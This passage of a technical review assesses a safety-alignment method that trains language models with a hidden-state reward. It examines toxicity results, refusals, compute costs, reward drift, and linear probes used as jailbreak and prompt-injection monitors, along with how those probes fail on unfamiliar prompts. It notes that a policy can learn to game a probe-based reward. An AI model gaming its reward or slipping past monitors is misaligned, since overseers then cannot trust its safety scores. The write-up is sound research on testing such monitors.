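The same table helps separate the effect of the new pairs from the effect of the preference confidence. IPO is similar to DPO but aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one. KTO learns from individual answers labelled good or bad, and SimPO uses no reference policy. The figures are average toxicity on Llama 2 7B, in per cent.

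| Training objective | Public data | New answers ranked by the hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.7 | 22.8 |
| IPO | 28.6 | 22.8 |
| KTO | 29.6 | 26.0 |
| SimPO | 28.2 | Not reported |
| cDPO with preference confidence | Not reported | 21.4 |

Moving from the public pairs to newly sampled ones lowers DPO's toxicity by 2.9 points. Adding the changing confidence and the reward-model updates lowers it by another 1.4. About two thirds of the method's advantage over DPO therefore comes from sampling answers once, ranking them with a reward model, and training on the result, which any developer can do with ordinary DPO. IPO and KTO gain even more from the new data, 5.8 and 3.6 points, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on the details of DPO.

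The remaining 1.4 points are less certain. The difference is smaller than the likely margin of error, and it varies widely between the collections. Averaged over the two classifiers, the full method is about 7 points better than DPO with the new pairs on Salad-Bench and 3.5 points better on the red-team prompts, but 6 points worse on Do-Not-Answer. A different mix of test prompts could make either method look safer.

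The results also don't show which part of the final step helps. The full method replaces certainty about the preference labels with a confidence, changes that confidence during training, and keeps updating the reward model. The researchers trained versions with a fixed confidence of 0.8 or 0.9, but they report only the XSTest results for these, not their toxicity. If cDPO with a fixed confidence also reached a toxicity of about 21.4%, re-ranking during training would have added nothing.

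The gain from the new pairs also has two possible causes, because both the writer and the labeller changed. A run using the public answers relabelled by the reward model would have separated these causes, but it is missing. The same run would have separated them in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

The remaining gap between the method and online DPO is also hard to attribute to a single cause. Online DPO samples new answers in every epoch (one pass through the training prompts) and ranks them with a separate 7B reward model. Before training, that model was better than the hybrid reward at picking safe answers, so better ranking could explain part of the gap. To test this, a developer could sample once, rank the answers with the 7B model, and train for the same number of epochs. A result near 17% would mean that most of online DPO's advantage came from the better reward model, and one near 21%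 that it came from fresh samples.

### Refusals, knowledge and the quality of answers

A model that refused everything would have a toxicity rate near zero, so it is also necessary to test whether the model still answers ordinary requests. Deng and colleagues used XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. GPT-4o sorted the answers into full refusals, partial refusals and full compliance.

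The researchers report that their method made the model refuse more unsafe prompts. XSTest is mainly meant to measure refusals of harmless prompts, but they show those results only as unlabelled bars in a chart and don't discuss the change in full refusals. They do mention that best-of-N selection produced noticeably more partial refusals, whether they selected responses with the hybrid reward or the trained reward model. Without published rates, readers can't tell how much of the fall in toxicity came with extra refusals of harmless prompts. The test also has only 250 harmless prompts, so if one model refused 10% of them, another would have to refuse about 16% for the difference to stand out clearly from chance.

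The model's general knowledge declined slightly. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, fell from 0.459 before training to 0.435 after it, while ordinary DPO left the score at 0.459. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a drop of 2.4 points. Guessing among four options scores 0.25, so the model lost about an eighth of its margin over guessing.

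The researchers consider the decline acceptable, given the conflict between safety and general ability. But the comparison doesn't show that greater safety requires such a loss. They didn't report MMLU for online DPO, which was safer still, or for DPO on the new pairs, which was nearly as safe as the full method. Either result would help show whether the loss comes from safety training in general or from something specific to this method, such as the confidence weighting.

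Two existing reward models also scored answers to general prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following. After training with the method, the average score from one reward model fell from −4.31 to −4.41, and the average from the other rose from −2.91 to −2.75. Both scored the method's answers higher than those from ordinary DPO. The results show no sign of a collapse in quality, but they conflict on whether quality rose or fell.

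The published examples show why a safe label is not enough. When asked how to get a fake ID, the trained 7B model replied that there was no such thing because governments issue identification cards. Both classifiers labelled this answer safe, though it is false and doesn't clearly refuse the request. In another answer, the model wrote that a named person has no credit cards "on file with us" and offered to help the user find a suitable card. The table pairs this answer with the request for insults, but it evidently belongs to an earlier prompt asking for the person's card numbers. The answer is safe in the most important sense because it reveals nothing private, but the model poses as a credit-card company instead of declining. These are only a few cases, and counting the clear refusals among the safe answers would show how typical they are.

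### How the published cost reaches 300

Deng and colleagues estimate computation in forward passes, counting one pass each time the model processes a text of 512 tokens. They assume that a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, requires twice as much computation. Training on one answer therefore takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes and training on a pair takes 6, so they put DPO's computation at twice that of SFT.

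For their own method they add one forward pass per prompt for the initial sampling, whatever the number of epochs. Over $E$ epochs its cost relative to SFT is

$$\frac{6E + 1}{3E} = 2 + \frac{1}{3E}.$$

With three epochs this is 2.11, which matches the published figure of 2.1. The paper doesn't give the number of epochs, and anything from three to six would round to 2.1.

Online DPO samples eight answers per prompt in every epoch. Each prompt has 128 tokens and each full sequence has 512, so the policy writes 384 tokens per answer. The researchers assume that the model processes the whole text again for each new token, first 128 tokens, then 129, and so on up to 511. Adding these up gives

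$$\frac{(128 + 511) \times 384}{2} = 122{,}688 \text{ tokens},$$

or about 240 forward passes of 512 tokens. Their own formula has 386 in place of 384 and comes to 241, but the result they print is 256. At 256 passes per answer, eight answers cost 2,048 passes. The published cost of online DPO is 688.3 times that of SFT, or 2,065 passes per prompt in each epoch, so sampling makes up more than 99% of it. Dividing 688.3 by 2.1 gives 328, the source of the "about 300".

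The table's 13B computation figures are the 7B figures multiplied by 13/7, and its Qwen2.5 figures are the same as those for Llama 2 7B. Because these are not separate measurements, the ratio of about 300 is necessarily the same for all three models.

### Charging both methods alike

The published count of 1 pass is inconsistent because it leaves out the answers the method also has to sample before training. If the method samples eight per prompt, as the online baseline does, the same counting rule gives 2,048 passes.

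An estimate of 256 forward passes per answer is far too high for normal practice. Software for running language models caches the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the model processes each token only once. Generating a 512-token sequence then takes about as much arithmetic as a single forward pass over it. One pass is therefore a fair estimate for a sampled answer, but it applies to every answer that either method samples.

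The table recalculates the computation on the same basis for every method. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, which assume three epochs, eight samples and one training pair per prompt. For online DPO, they add 15 passes per epoch: 6 for the DPO update, and the 9 that the paper describes for scoring the answers and training the reward model. The published total implies 17 passes, and the paper doesn't explain the other two.

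| Forward passes per prompt over three epochs | Published count | Both without a cache | Both with a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues' method: sampling | 1 | 2,048 | 8 |
| Deng and colleagues' method: training | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Online DPO: sampling | 6,144 | 6,144 | 24 |
| Online DPO: scoring and training | 51 | 45 | 45 |
| Total for online DPO ÷ total for the method | 326 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

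Without a cache, sampling accounts for almost all of the computation in both totals. Online DPO samples once in each of the three epochs, while the method samples only once in total, so it reduces computation by a factor almost exactly equal to the number of epochs. With six epochs, the reduction would be nearly sixfold.

With a cache, online DPO takes 69 passes and the method takes 26, a reduction of about 2.7-fold, or 2.9-fold with the unexplained two passes included. More epochs increase the reduction much less here, because training then accounts for most of the method's computation. The reduction is 3.1-fold at six epochs and cannot exceed 23/6, or about 3.8-fold.

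The actual saving could be smaller or larger than estimated. Software built for fast sampling may not return the hidden states that the hybrid reward needs. The developer would then have to run all eight answers through the policy again, which adds 8 passes and reduces the saving to twofold. On the other hand, the count includes only one pass per prompt in each epoch for training the 7B reward model. Training it in full would take more computation, although a developer who already has a suitable reward model can skip that step.

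Online DPO could also sample two answers per prompt instead of eight. Three epochs would then take 33 passes, only 1.3 times as many as the re-ranking method takes with eight answers. Whether two answers are enough for safety training depends on how often the policy gives a safe one.

The control proposed earlier, which samples once and ranks with the 7B model, would take 35 passes by the same count, about a third more than the method and half as many as online DPO. If its toxicity were close to online DPO's, it would be the better use of computation.

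### Sampling time in practice

Counting arithmetic operations can understate how long sampling takes. To write each token, a graphics processor must read all the model's weights from memory, about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. An Nvidia A100 reads about 2 terabytes a second, so writing a 384-token answer takes at least 2.7 seconds. The arithmetic for a forward pass over the finished answer takes about 0.02 seconds at the chip's top speed. Answers written in the same batch share each read, so with 128 answers in a batch, the reading time is also about 0.02 seconds per answer.

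*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise lists memory bandwidth as the limit on generation and computing power as the limit on weight updates. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, it puts generation at 30 to 45 seconds of a 50-to-75-second training step.

Even if sampling were slow, the three-epoch saving would be about threefold, not 300-fold, because the method's initial sampling would slow by the same factor. The saving would be 2.9-fold if generating an answer took as long as ten forward passes, and 3.0-fold if it took as long as a hundred.

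Timings from real preference training suggest a smaller saving still. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with an iterative form of DPO. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote five answers to about 21,000 general prompts, and a stronger model rated them alongside an answer of its own. The policy then trained on pairs with clearly different ratings. On four A100s, each round took:

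- 3 to 4 hours to generate the answers;
- about 2 hours to rate them, using many parallel requests to an outside model;
- 6 to 8 hours to train.

The three rounds took 33 to 42 hours in total. Sampling and rating only in the first round, with the same amount of training, would have taken 23 to 30 hours, so the full procedure took about 1.4 times as long. Training has a larger share here than in the count above because each prompt can supply several pairs, and the first Mistral round had about three per prompt. The experiments date from 2024, and newer hardware and software would probably shorten every stage, though not equally.

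Tsai and colleagues generated about 107,000 answers per round, at 0.4 to 0.5 GPU-seconds each. At that speed, another round of sampling with eight new answers to each of 10,000 safety prompts would take 9 to 12 GPU-hours. That is very little for a large laboratory but might matter a good deal to a small research group with one or two GPUs.

Taking more samples also did not clearly improve the results. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 43.9% and 46.0% whether it generated one, three, five or seven answers per prompt. However, the number of training pairs varied along with the number of samples, and the candidates always included the stronger model's answer, so a good answer was usually available. Cutting the number of samples would be riskier in safety training without a stronger model's answers.

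Sampling takes up a larger share of training time when reinforcement learning is used to teach models to reason, since their answers can be long and each update needs many of them. With GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 196 seconds of sampling in a 272-second step. *SPEC-RL* (2025) reports 310 seconds out of 505 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Even at these proportions, sampling in one of three epochs instead of all three would make training only 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast.

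*SPEC-RL* also describes a faster way to sample new answers. For each old answer, the method keeps the opening part that passes a check against the current policy and generates only the rest. This cut the average step from 505 to 346 seconds and the whole run from 12.6 to 8.7 hours. If the technique worked as well in safety training, it would reduce the computation that re-ranking is designed to avoid, while still giving the developer new answers from the current policy.

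## Whether the reward stays reliable as the policy and prompts change

The hybrid reward can become less accurate as training changes the policy's hidden states (representation drift), or when a developer uses it on requests unlike the PKU-SafeRLHF questions it learned from (prompt shift).

### Selection before and after one epoch

Deng and colleagues repeated their selection test after one epoch of training. The trained policy wrote eight new answers to each prompt, and the hybrid reward and the separately trained 7B reward model each ranked them. The table gives the percentage of answers that were unsafe.

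| Answers judged | Before training | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| All eight samples | 33.4 | 20.2 |
| Hybrid reward's top choice | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| 7B reward model's top choice | 16.2 | 7.0 |
| Hybrid reward's top two | 23.5 | 12.5 |
| 7B reward model's top two | 20.2 | 10.1 |
| Hybrid reward's top four | 27.3 | 14.2 |
| 7B reward model's top four | 26.8 | 15.7 |

The hybrid reward's top choice was unsafe 38% less often than the average answer before training and 41% less often afterwards. The 7B model's top choice improved more, from 51% less often to 65%. If the 7B model's top choice counts as the best achievable result, the hybrid reward made 73% of the possible reduction before training (12.5 of 17.2 points) and 62% after it (8.2 of 13.2). This fall looks like the effect of drift, but it came from the 7B model's larger improvement.

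Drift could still have contributed. With fewer unsafe answers overall, more pools should contain a safe answer, which makes selection easier. A hybrid reward unaffected by drift might have gained as much from this as the 7B model did.

The second test is too small to be conclusive. The published percentages for each type of harm imply about 4,000 prompts before training and only 500 afterwards. Seven fewer unsafe choices among those 500 would have kept the hybrid reward's share at 73%. The other rows show no decline. For the top two answers, the share was 75% before training and 76% after, and among the top four, the hybrid reward's choices ended up safer than the 7B model's.

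The hybrid reward still worked after one epoch, since the 8-point gap between its top choice and the average answer is well outside the roughly 3-point margin of error. Deng and colleagues also compared its selections with the policy's greedy output, in which the model always writes the most likely next token. The selected answers were less toxic at every plotted point, up to step 1,200.

None of this shows that updating the reward model on every batch kept it accurate. Testing that would have required a second set of classifiers, frozen at the start and tested on the same answers. If the frozen set had done equally well, one epoch of DPO would have changed the relevant hidden states too little to matter.

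### Which harms remained

Deng and colleagues also compare 11 categories of harm in the unsafe answers that each reward model selected. The proportions were similar after 1,200 steps, when non-violent crime made up 36.8% of the hybrid reward's unsafe selections and 36.1% of the 7B model's, and violent crime made up 22.8% and 24.6%. The proportions differed more at step 300, when violent crime made up 25.0% and 18.0%. The researchers take the similarity as a sign that their method stays close to the online one.

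The similarity is weak evidence, because answers chosen at random would also match fairly well. Before training, about 4% of the unsafe answers among the hybrid reward's top choices would have had to change category to match the 7B model's mix, compared with about 6% for the unselected samples. The mix of harms therefore depends mostly on what the prompts ask for. Two reward models could also pick different answers to every prompt and still produce the same mix. The published row for the hybrid reward's top choices after one epoch adds up to 103%, and most of its figures seem to be shifted by one column, so it can't be used for comparison.

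The rate of each kind of unsafe answer among all sampled answers, found by multiplying the two published figures, is more informative than its share. Answers that helped with non-violent crime fell from 13.5% to 6.7%, and those that helped with violent crime fell from 5.8% to 2.6%. Answers that violated someone's privacy rose slightly, from 4.0% to 4.8%. Either the 500 later prompts included more requests for private information, or training did not reduce privacy violations while it roughly halved the other two harms.

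The hybrid reward may be part of the reason. Its top two answers to each of the 500 prompts included 34 privacy violations, compared with 20 for the 7B model. This gap of 14 is more than half of the total difference of 24 unsafe answers between the two. These counts are small, and before training the two reward models were about equally good on privacy. Still, an average toxicity rate can fall a lot while the reward fails on one type of request.

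### A reward model that reads the policy as it changes

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes R2M, a different way to adapt a reward model to a changing policy. R2M keeps a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model, which summarises each answer in a single vector. An attention module uses that vector to gather relevant information from the policy's last-layer hidden state at every token into a second vector. The final score comes from a weighted mixture of the two. The first vector starts with all the weight, and its share falls along a cosine curve to a fixed minimum during training.

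After each policy update, R2M trains only the attention module and the layer that produces the score. Like Deng and colleagues' updates, it takes its labels from its own ranking, treating the highest-scoring answer in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. A second part of the loss pushes the scores within a group further apart.

Training a reward model on labels it made itself need not make it worse. On a test set of general preference pairs, the original reward model was 72.3% accurate. Adding the untrained module lowered accuracy to 68.3% with a Qwen2.5 3B policy and 69.2% with a Llama 3 8B policy. Training alongside those policies raised accuracy to 77.4% and 78.6%, respectively. The test set's labels came from outside the reward model, so the gain isn't just the model becoming more confident in its own labels. However, the test used existing pairs, so it doesn't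 show how well R2M ranks the trained policy's latest answers.

The experiments with the trained policies separate the effect of updating from that of the hidden states. All the runs below use the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO. The dialogue column gives length-adjusted win rates for Llama 3 8B, and the summary column gives win rates for Pythia 2.8B.

| Reward model | Dialogue | Summaries |
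|---|---|---|
| Frozen, reads text only | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Reads text only, scoring layer updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, module never trained | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The second row matters most for Deng and colleagues' method. Updating a reward model on its own rankings helped in dialogue but lowered performance by more than 8 points in summarisation. The third row shows that a reward model can't use a policy's hidden states until it has been trained to do so. In dialogue, replacing those hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, about the same as leaving the module untrained.

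Some of R2M's gain may not come from following the policy. In dialogue, R2M still reached 31.5% when trained without preference pairs, using only the part of the loss that spreads the scores apart. The supporting theorem bounds the reward model's error by the sum of two terms. R2M shrinks one but doesn't change the other, which seems to represent the shift in the policy's distribution.

This work includes no published safety test of R2M. R2M also still runs a full reward model on every answer, so it loses the hybrid reward's main saving in compute. It is better evidence that hidden states can supplement a reward model during training than that they can replace one.

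### Refitting a probe on fresh results

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, refit a linear probe throughout reinforcement learning. Their method, POISE, trains models on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check each answer and supply the reward. The probe predicts the policy's average reward on each prompt. POISE subtracts this prediction, known as a baseline, from the actual reward, so a correct answer to a hard problem influences training more than a correct answer to an easy one.

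For each prompt, the policy generates two answers. The probe takes as input averaged hidden states from the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, along with measures of the policy's uncertainty about its tokens. It predicts each answer's baseline from the other answer. Suppose the first answer is correct and earns 1, the second is wrong and earns 0, and the probe predicts a baseline of 0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first answer's adjusted reward is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the second's is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

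The swap matters because a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer it adjusts leaves the average direction of training unchanged. In symbols, if $b$ is independent of $y$ given the prompt, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A bad prediction makes training noisier but doesn't teach the policy to prefer worse answers. A safety reward has no such protection. If the hybrid reward wrongly scores a harmful answer above a refusal, training pushes the policy towards the harmful answer.

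POISE updates its probe at every step, using the newest results and stored results from recent steps. Choi and colleagues report that the probe's predictions stayed stable throughout training, and that before training began it was often as accurate as a separate prediction model the size of the policy. The probe can stay accurate as the policy changes because a checking program labels every new answer. Deng and colleagues' updates lack this outside information. To copy POISE in safety training, a developer would need to have people or an independent safety classifier label some of the current policy's answers, and then refit the hidden-state classifiers on those answers.

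### A weak annotator offline and online

A reward model can become unreliable when the answers it scores change, even if its hidden states don't drift. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) fine-tuned small language models of 125 or 500 million parameters on 30% of a human-labelled preference dataset. They used each small model to rank the remaining pairs, then trained a larger policy on those pairs. The small model was separate from the policy, so training the policy didn't change the small model's hidden states.

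The researchers multiply the DPO loss for each pair by a weight based on the annotator's confidence:

$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big),$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Equal scores give a weight of 0, and a lead of 0.8 gives 0.38. This differs from conservative DPO, which would train the policy towards a 69% preference for that pair. Here the policy still trains towards certainty, but the pair has only 38% of its usual influence.

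This approach often did better than training on human labels with existing pairs, but it worked badly when the annotator had to rank new answers from the policy. The table gives gold reward accuracy for Qwen2.5 3B, which is how often an outside reward model scores the trained policy's answer above the answer of the same model after SFT alone.

| Training | HH-RLHF (dialogue) | TL;DR (summaries) |
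|---|---|---|
| Confidence weighting, existing pairs | 73.3% | 62.7% |
| Confidence weighting, new answers from the policy | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Online DPO with a dedicated reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |

Afzali and colleagues give two sets of figures for the first row. The figures above come from their table of results for different policy sizes. Their direct comparison of offline and online training lists 61.3% and 56.6%, which match the results for a different policy, OPT 13B, elsewhere in the paper, so the figures above are more likely to be right. Online training does worse in both sets.

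Online DPO did best of all with a dedicated reward model that was also small, at about 500 million parameters, so fresh answers were not in themselves the problem. The weak annotator was the likely cause. It had learned from existing pairs, and Afzali and colleagues argue that the policy's new answers were too different from those pairs. As evidence, they show that the two sets of answers occupy separate regions in a two-dimensional plot. They don't report how accurately the annotator ranked the new answers. Two answers from the same policy may also be more alike than two from a public dataset, and so harder to rank even without a shift.

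These results show that a reward model can be useful on the kind of pairs it learned from and nearly useless on the policy's own answers. The hybrid reward faces the same risk, although it passed its selection tests on the policy's own samples. The results don't support re-ranking old samples, because the existing pairs came from public datasets and so the experiment doesn't compare answers sampled once from the policy with answers sampled repeatedly.

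The mix of training prompts matters too. When Afzali and colleagues trained the annotator on 20% harmlessness pairs and 80% helpfulness pairs, the policy's harmlessness score was 56.1%, compared with 60.5% for an even mix.

### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

The clearest evidence that prompt shift could make such a reward unreliable comes from research on detecting malicious requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the last token's hidden state in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, each to separate one collection of malicious prompts from ordinary instructions. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same collections. But the classifiers recognised 0% to 30.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, which was absent from training, and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. Larger models did no better. With one of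 the training sets, the classifier recognised 7.5% of HarmBench prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5% on the 70B model.

Further experiments suggest that the probes rely on superficial cues. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. When GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still labelled 63% to 92% of the resulting harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded these harmless requests, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also labelled as malicious 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which often contain words such as "kill".

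These results show a serious problem for a detector, but a smaller one for a reward model. A detector needs a fixed threshold, and the scores for a new collection of prompts can all fall below it while staying in the right order. Suppose a probe's threshold is 0, and it scores new malicious prompts around −0.5 and new harmless ones around −2. It detects none of the malicious prompts, yet it ranks every one above every harmless prompt. A reward model depends only on differences between scores, so it could still work after such a shift.

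A study that measures ranking finds a smaller drop in performance. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 collections of jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chat, each time training on all but one and testing on the one left out. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 81% on HarmBench, still far below the near-perfect results on familiar data. The probes were trained on many collections instead of one, so the choice of measure accounts for only part of the difference from Wang, Wei and colleagues' results. David and Fomin also cite a 2026 study by Fomin in which leaving the test collection out of training lowered AUC by 8 to 16 points.

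Their own remedy is to add a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the input, then apply the probe to the hidden state at the end of that instruction. On average over nine collections, this raised AUC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, whose AUC was already high. On HarmBench, it raised Llama's AUC from 81% to 91%. The labels in the instruction hardly affected the ranking, since asking the model to choose between "A" and "B" worked about as well as using "malicious" and "benign".

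Adding a sentence can also reduce performance. An instruction to read the message carefully, with no mention of classification, lowered Llama's AUC on one collection from 83% to 63%. The hidden state at the end of a text, which the hybrid reward also uses, evidently depends on the text's wording as well as its content.

A developer could try adding the instruction suffix after each answer during training and having the classifiers read the hidden state at the end of the suffix. This wouldn't change the answer's probability, because the suffix comes after it. Adding 29 tokens, the length of David and Fomin's main suffix, to a 512-token sequence would increase computation by about 6%. Their results are for user prompts, so it's uncertain whether the suffix would help rank answers.

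### Probes as monitors and as rewards

Developers already use probes to monitor deployed language models. David and Fomin cite Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who run probes at production scale that combine hidden states from many positions. Probes are attractive because they need little extra compute and memory. In David and Fomin's design, a monitor adds a 29-token instruction and a few megabytes of memory, reads the hidden state, and then discards the instruction so that the user's answer does not change.

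David and Fomin quote a 2025 result by McKenzie and colleagues, in which a probe tested on unfamiliar data caught 43% of the target cases and falsely flagged 1% of the rest. The best monitor built from a full language model caught about 55%. If one request in a thousand is malicious, then out of 100,000 requests the probe would catch 43 of the 100 malicious ones and falsely flag 999 others. These error rates are acceptable only for some purposes, such as selecting requests for a slower, more accurate system to check.

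Supplying a training reward is harder than monitoring, partly because a reward model has to choose between answers to the same harmful request, while a monitor usually separates very different texts, such as an attack and an ordinary question. Cues in the request can't help the reward model choose, which rules out some of the shortcuts that Wang, Wei and colleagues found. It could still rely on cues in the answers, such as length or stock refusal phrases.

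The size of the score also matters more in training than in monitoring. A monitor only has to put cases on the correct side of a threshold, but in Deng and colleagues' method an overconfident reward sets the wrong target even if it ranks every pair correctly.

Errors also have more lasting effects in a reward model than in a monitor. When a monitor misses a harmful answer, one user sees it, but a reward model's mistakes change the policy. The damage depends on how those mistakes are distributed. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly. If its errors are scattered at random, the correct labels outweigh them on every type of request, but if they all occur on privacy requests, the policy learns to violate people's privacy despite the same overall accuracy.

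When a probe's scores are used as a reward, they change the model the probe reads, so the policy may learn to score well without the intended change in behaviour. A monitor usually avoids this problem because the model doesn't change in response to its scores. Deng and colleagues' method reduces the risk somewhat, because the reward scores one fixed set of answers instead of everything the policy tries during training. Outside classifiers also found fewer unsafe answers after training, which is some independent evidence that behaviour did change in their experiments. Neither point guarantees the same result in a longer run or with another model.

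### Testing the reward during training

A developer can test for both kinds of shift before relying on the reward. For prompt shift, the test prompts should come from sources or types of harm not used to fit the classifiers. A random split of one dataset isn't enough, as the near-perfect accuracy in *False Sense of Security* shows. For example, a developer could leave out all privacy requests when fitting the classifiers, then measure how well the reward selects answers to them. This would show whether the reward has learned something general about safety. The test answers should include safe ones without stock refusal phrases.

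The judge should be a safety classifier that was not used to label the data or select the answers. People should check a sample of the cases where the judge and the reward disagree. Results are also needed for each type of harm, because an average could hide a failure such as the possible one on privacy.

For representation drift, the developer can have the current policy write eight answers to each of 500 fixed prompts every few hundred steps. The judge labels the answers, and the developer measures how often the reward scores a safe answer above an unsafe one from the same pool. Scoring the same answers in three ways helps locate a fault:

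- the original classifiers, using hidden states from a frozen copy of the starting policy;
- the original classifiers, using hidden states from the current policy;
- the updated classifiers, using hidden states from the current policy.

If accuracy is high with the starting policy's hidden states but low with the current ones, the problem is representation drift, and the third result shows whether the updates repair it. If accuracy is low even with the starting policy's hidden states, the new answers are probably too unfamiliar or too alike for the original classifiers to rank. The developer can then refit the classifiers on newly labelled answers or use a separate reward model.

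Each test of this kind adds about 6% to the compute needed for training. Sampling the answers, judging them and computing both sets of hidden states takes about four forward passes per answer, or 16,000 in total. Training on 10,000 prompts for three epochs takes about 260,000, by the count in the previous section. A test with 500 prompts would detect a large failure but not a small decline. Confirming a fall from 73% to 62% of the achievable reduction would take several thousand prompts.

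The developer can also compare the reward's scores with the judge's findings over time. If the average score for the policy's current answers keeps rising while the judge finds no fewer unsafe ones, the score has stopped measuring safety, and the developer should pause training until the classifiers pass the test again.

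## Choosing between this and other remedies

Remedies for distribution shift range from fine-tuning on existing safe answers to sampling new ones throughout training. They differ in how many answers the developer samples and in the source of the preference signal, which determines which answer counts as better. Recent experiments suggest that this source matters about as much as the sampling, though discussions of distribution shift usually focus on the sampling.

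### Fine-tuning on preferred answers first

SFT needs no new answers or reward model, and it takes about half as much computation as DPO. It brings the policy closer to the answers in the preference pairs. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the model's safety rate after DPO was 16 points higher when they had first fine-tuned it on safe answers.

Preferred answers are not always safe, however, and imitating them can make a model less safe. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, trained several models on a smaller release of PKU-SafeRLHF. On the dataset's own prompts, SFT raised the share of Qwen2.5 7B's answers that MD-Judge marked unsafe from 32% to 71%. By a second judge, from Nvidia, the share rose from 13% to 53%. DPO on the same data lowered the share to 21% by MD-Judge and 7% by the Nvidia judge.

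This is probably because many preferred answers in this dataset are only the less harmful of two bad ones. SFT trains the model to copy such an answer, while DPO trains it on the contrast between the two. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, SFT on PKU-SafeRLHF barely changed the same model's toxicity, so the choice of answers seems to matter a great deal. A developer should fine-tune on answers labelled safe, whether or not they were preferred in their pairs.

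### Sampling throughout training

By the earlier count, online DPO takes about 2.7 times as much computation as the hidden-state method, but it gave the lowest average toxicity for all three models that Deng and colleagues tested. Iterative DPO is the same procedure done in a few large rounds.

The proof in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that each round of online DPO improves the next assumes that labels are drawn from the true preferences. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested the effect of noisy labels. They trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue data and measured its average win rate against the starting model and the dataset's preferred answers. With 30% label noise, iterative DPO still did better than offline DPO, 54% to 49%. With 45% noise, where labels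 are little better than random, iterative DPO scored 19% after the first round, 13% after the second and 11% after the third, while offline DPO scored 38%. The reward model had learned from the noisy labels, and its mistakes carried over to the new answers it labelled in each round.

Repeated rounds can cause trouble even with accurate labels. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse IPO, the DPO variant that aims for a fixed gap between answers. If $P_{ij}$ is the chance that people prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$, and $\mu_j$ is the probability of sampling answer $j$ for a comparison, the optimal policy is

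$$\pi^*(i) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\,\exp\Big(\eta \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j\Big),$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker KL penalty. Suppose a prompt has two possible refusals, equally likely at first, and people prefer the first 75% of the time. Whatever the sampling probabilities, the two sums differ by 0.25. With $\eta$ at 4, the odds of the first refusal therefore become $e$, or 2.7, to 1, which gives it a probability of 73%. If the reference stays fixed, it remains at 73% however many rounds follow. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, the odds multiply by 2.7 every time, and after five rounds the first refusal has a probability of 99.3%.

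Chen, He and colleagues prove that this kind of collapse can occur when preferences are consistent, updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy. If preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy can oscillate instead. They extend the analysis to online DPO, where collapse is the more relevant danger because a reward model that gives each answer a single score can't produce circular preferences. They also identify settings that guarantee stability, which depend mainly on the proportion of new samples and how far each round updates the reference.

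This complicates the earlier finding by Huang, Jiang and colleagues that updating the reference model can prevent a different failure. A developer who updates it should limit the number of rounds and track how varied the answers are. Collapsing onto one refusal is not unsafe in itself, but the model may start giving that refusal to harmless questions too.

### Sampling once, selectively or not at all

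Statistical rejection sampling is an earlier way to get most of the benefit from a single round. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, explains that if DPO is seen as estimating the optimal policy, its data should in theory come from that policy, not from the starting model. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), Liu, Zhao and colleagues therefore sample 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and use a trained reward model to select 8 that approximate samples from the optimal policy.

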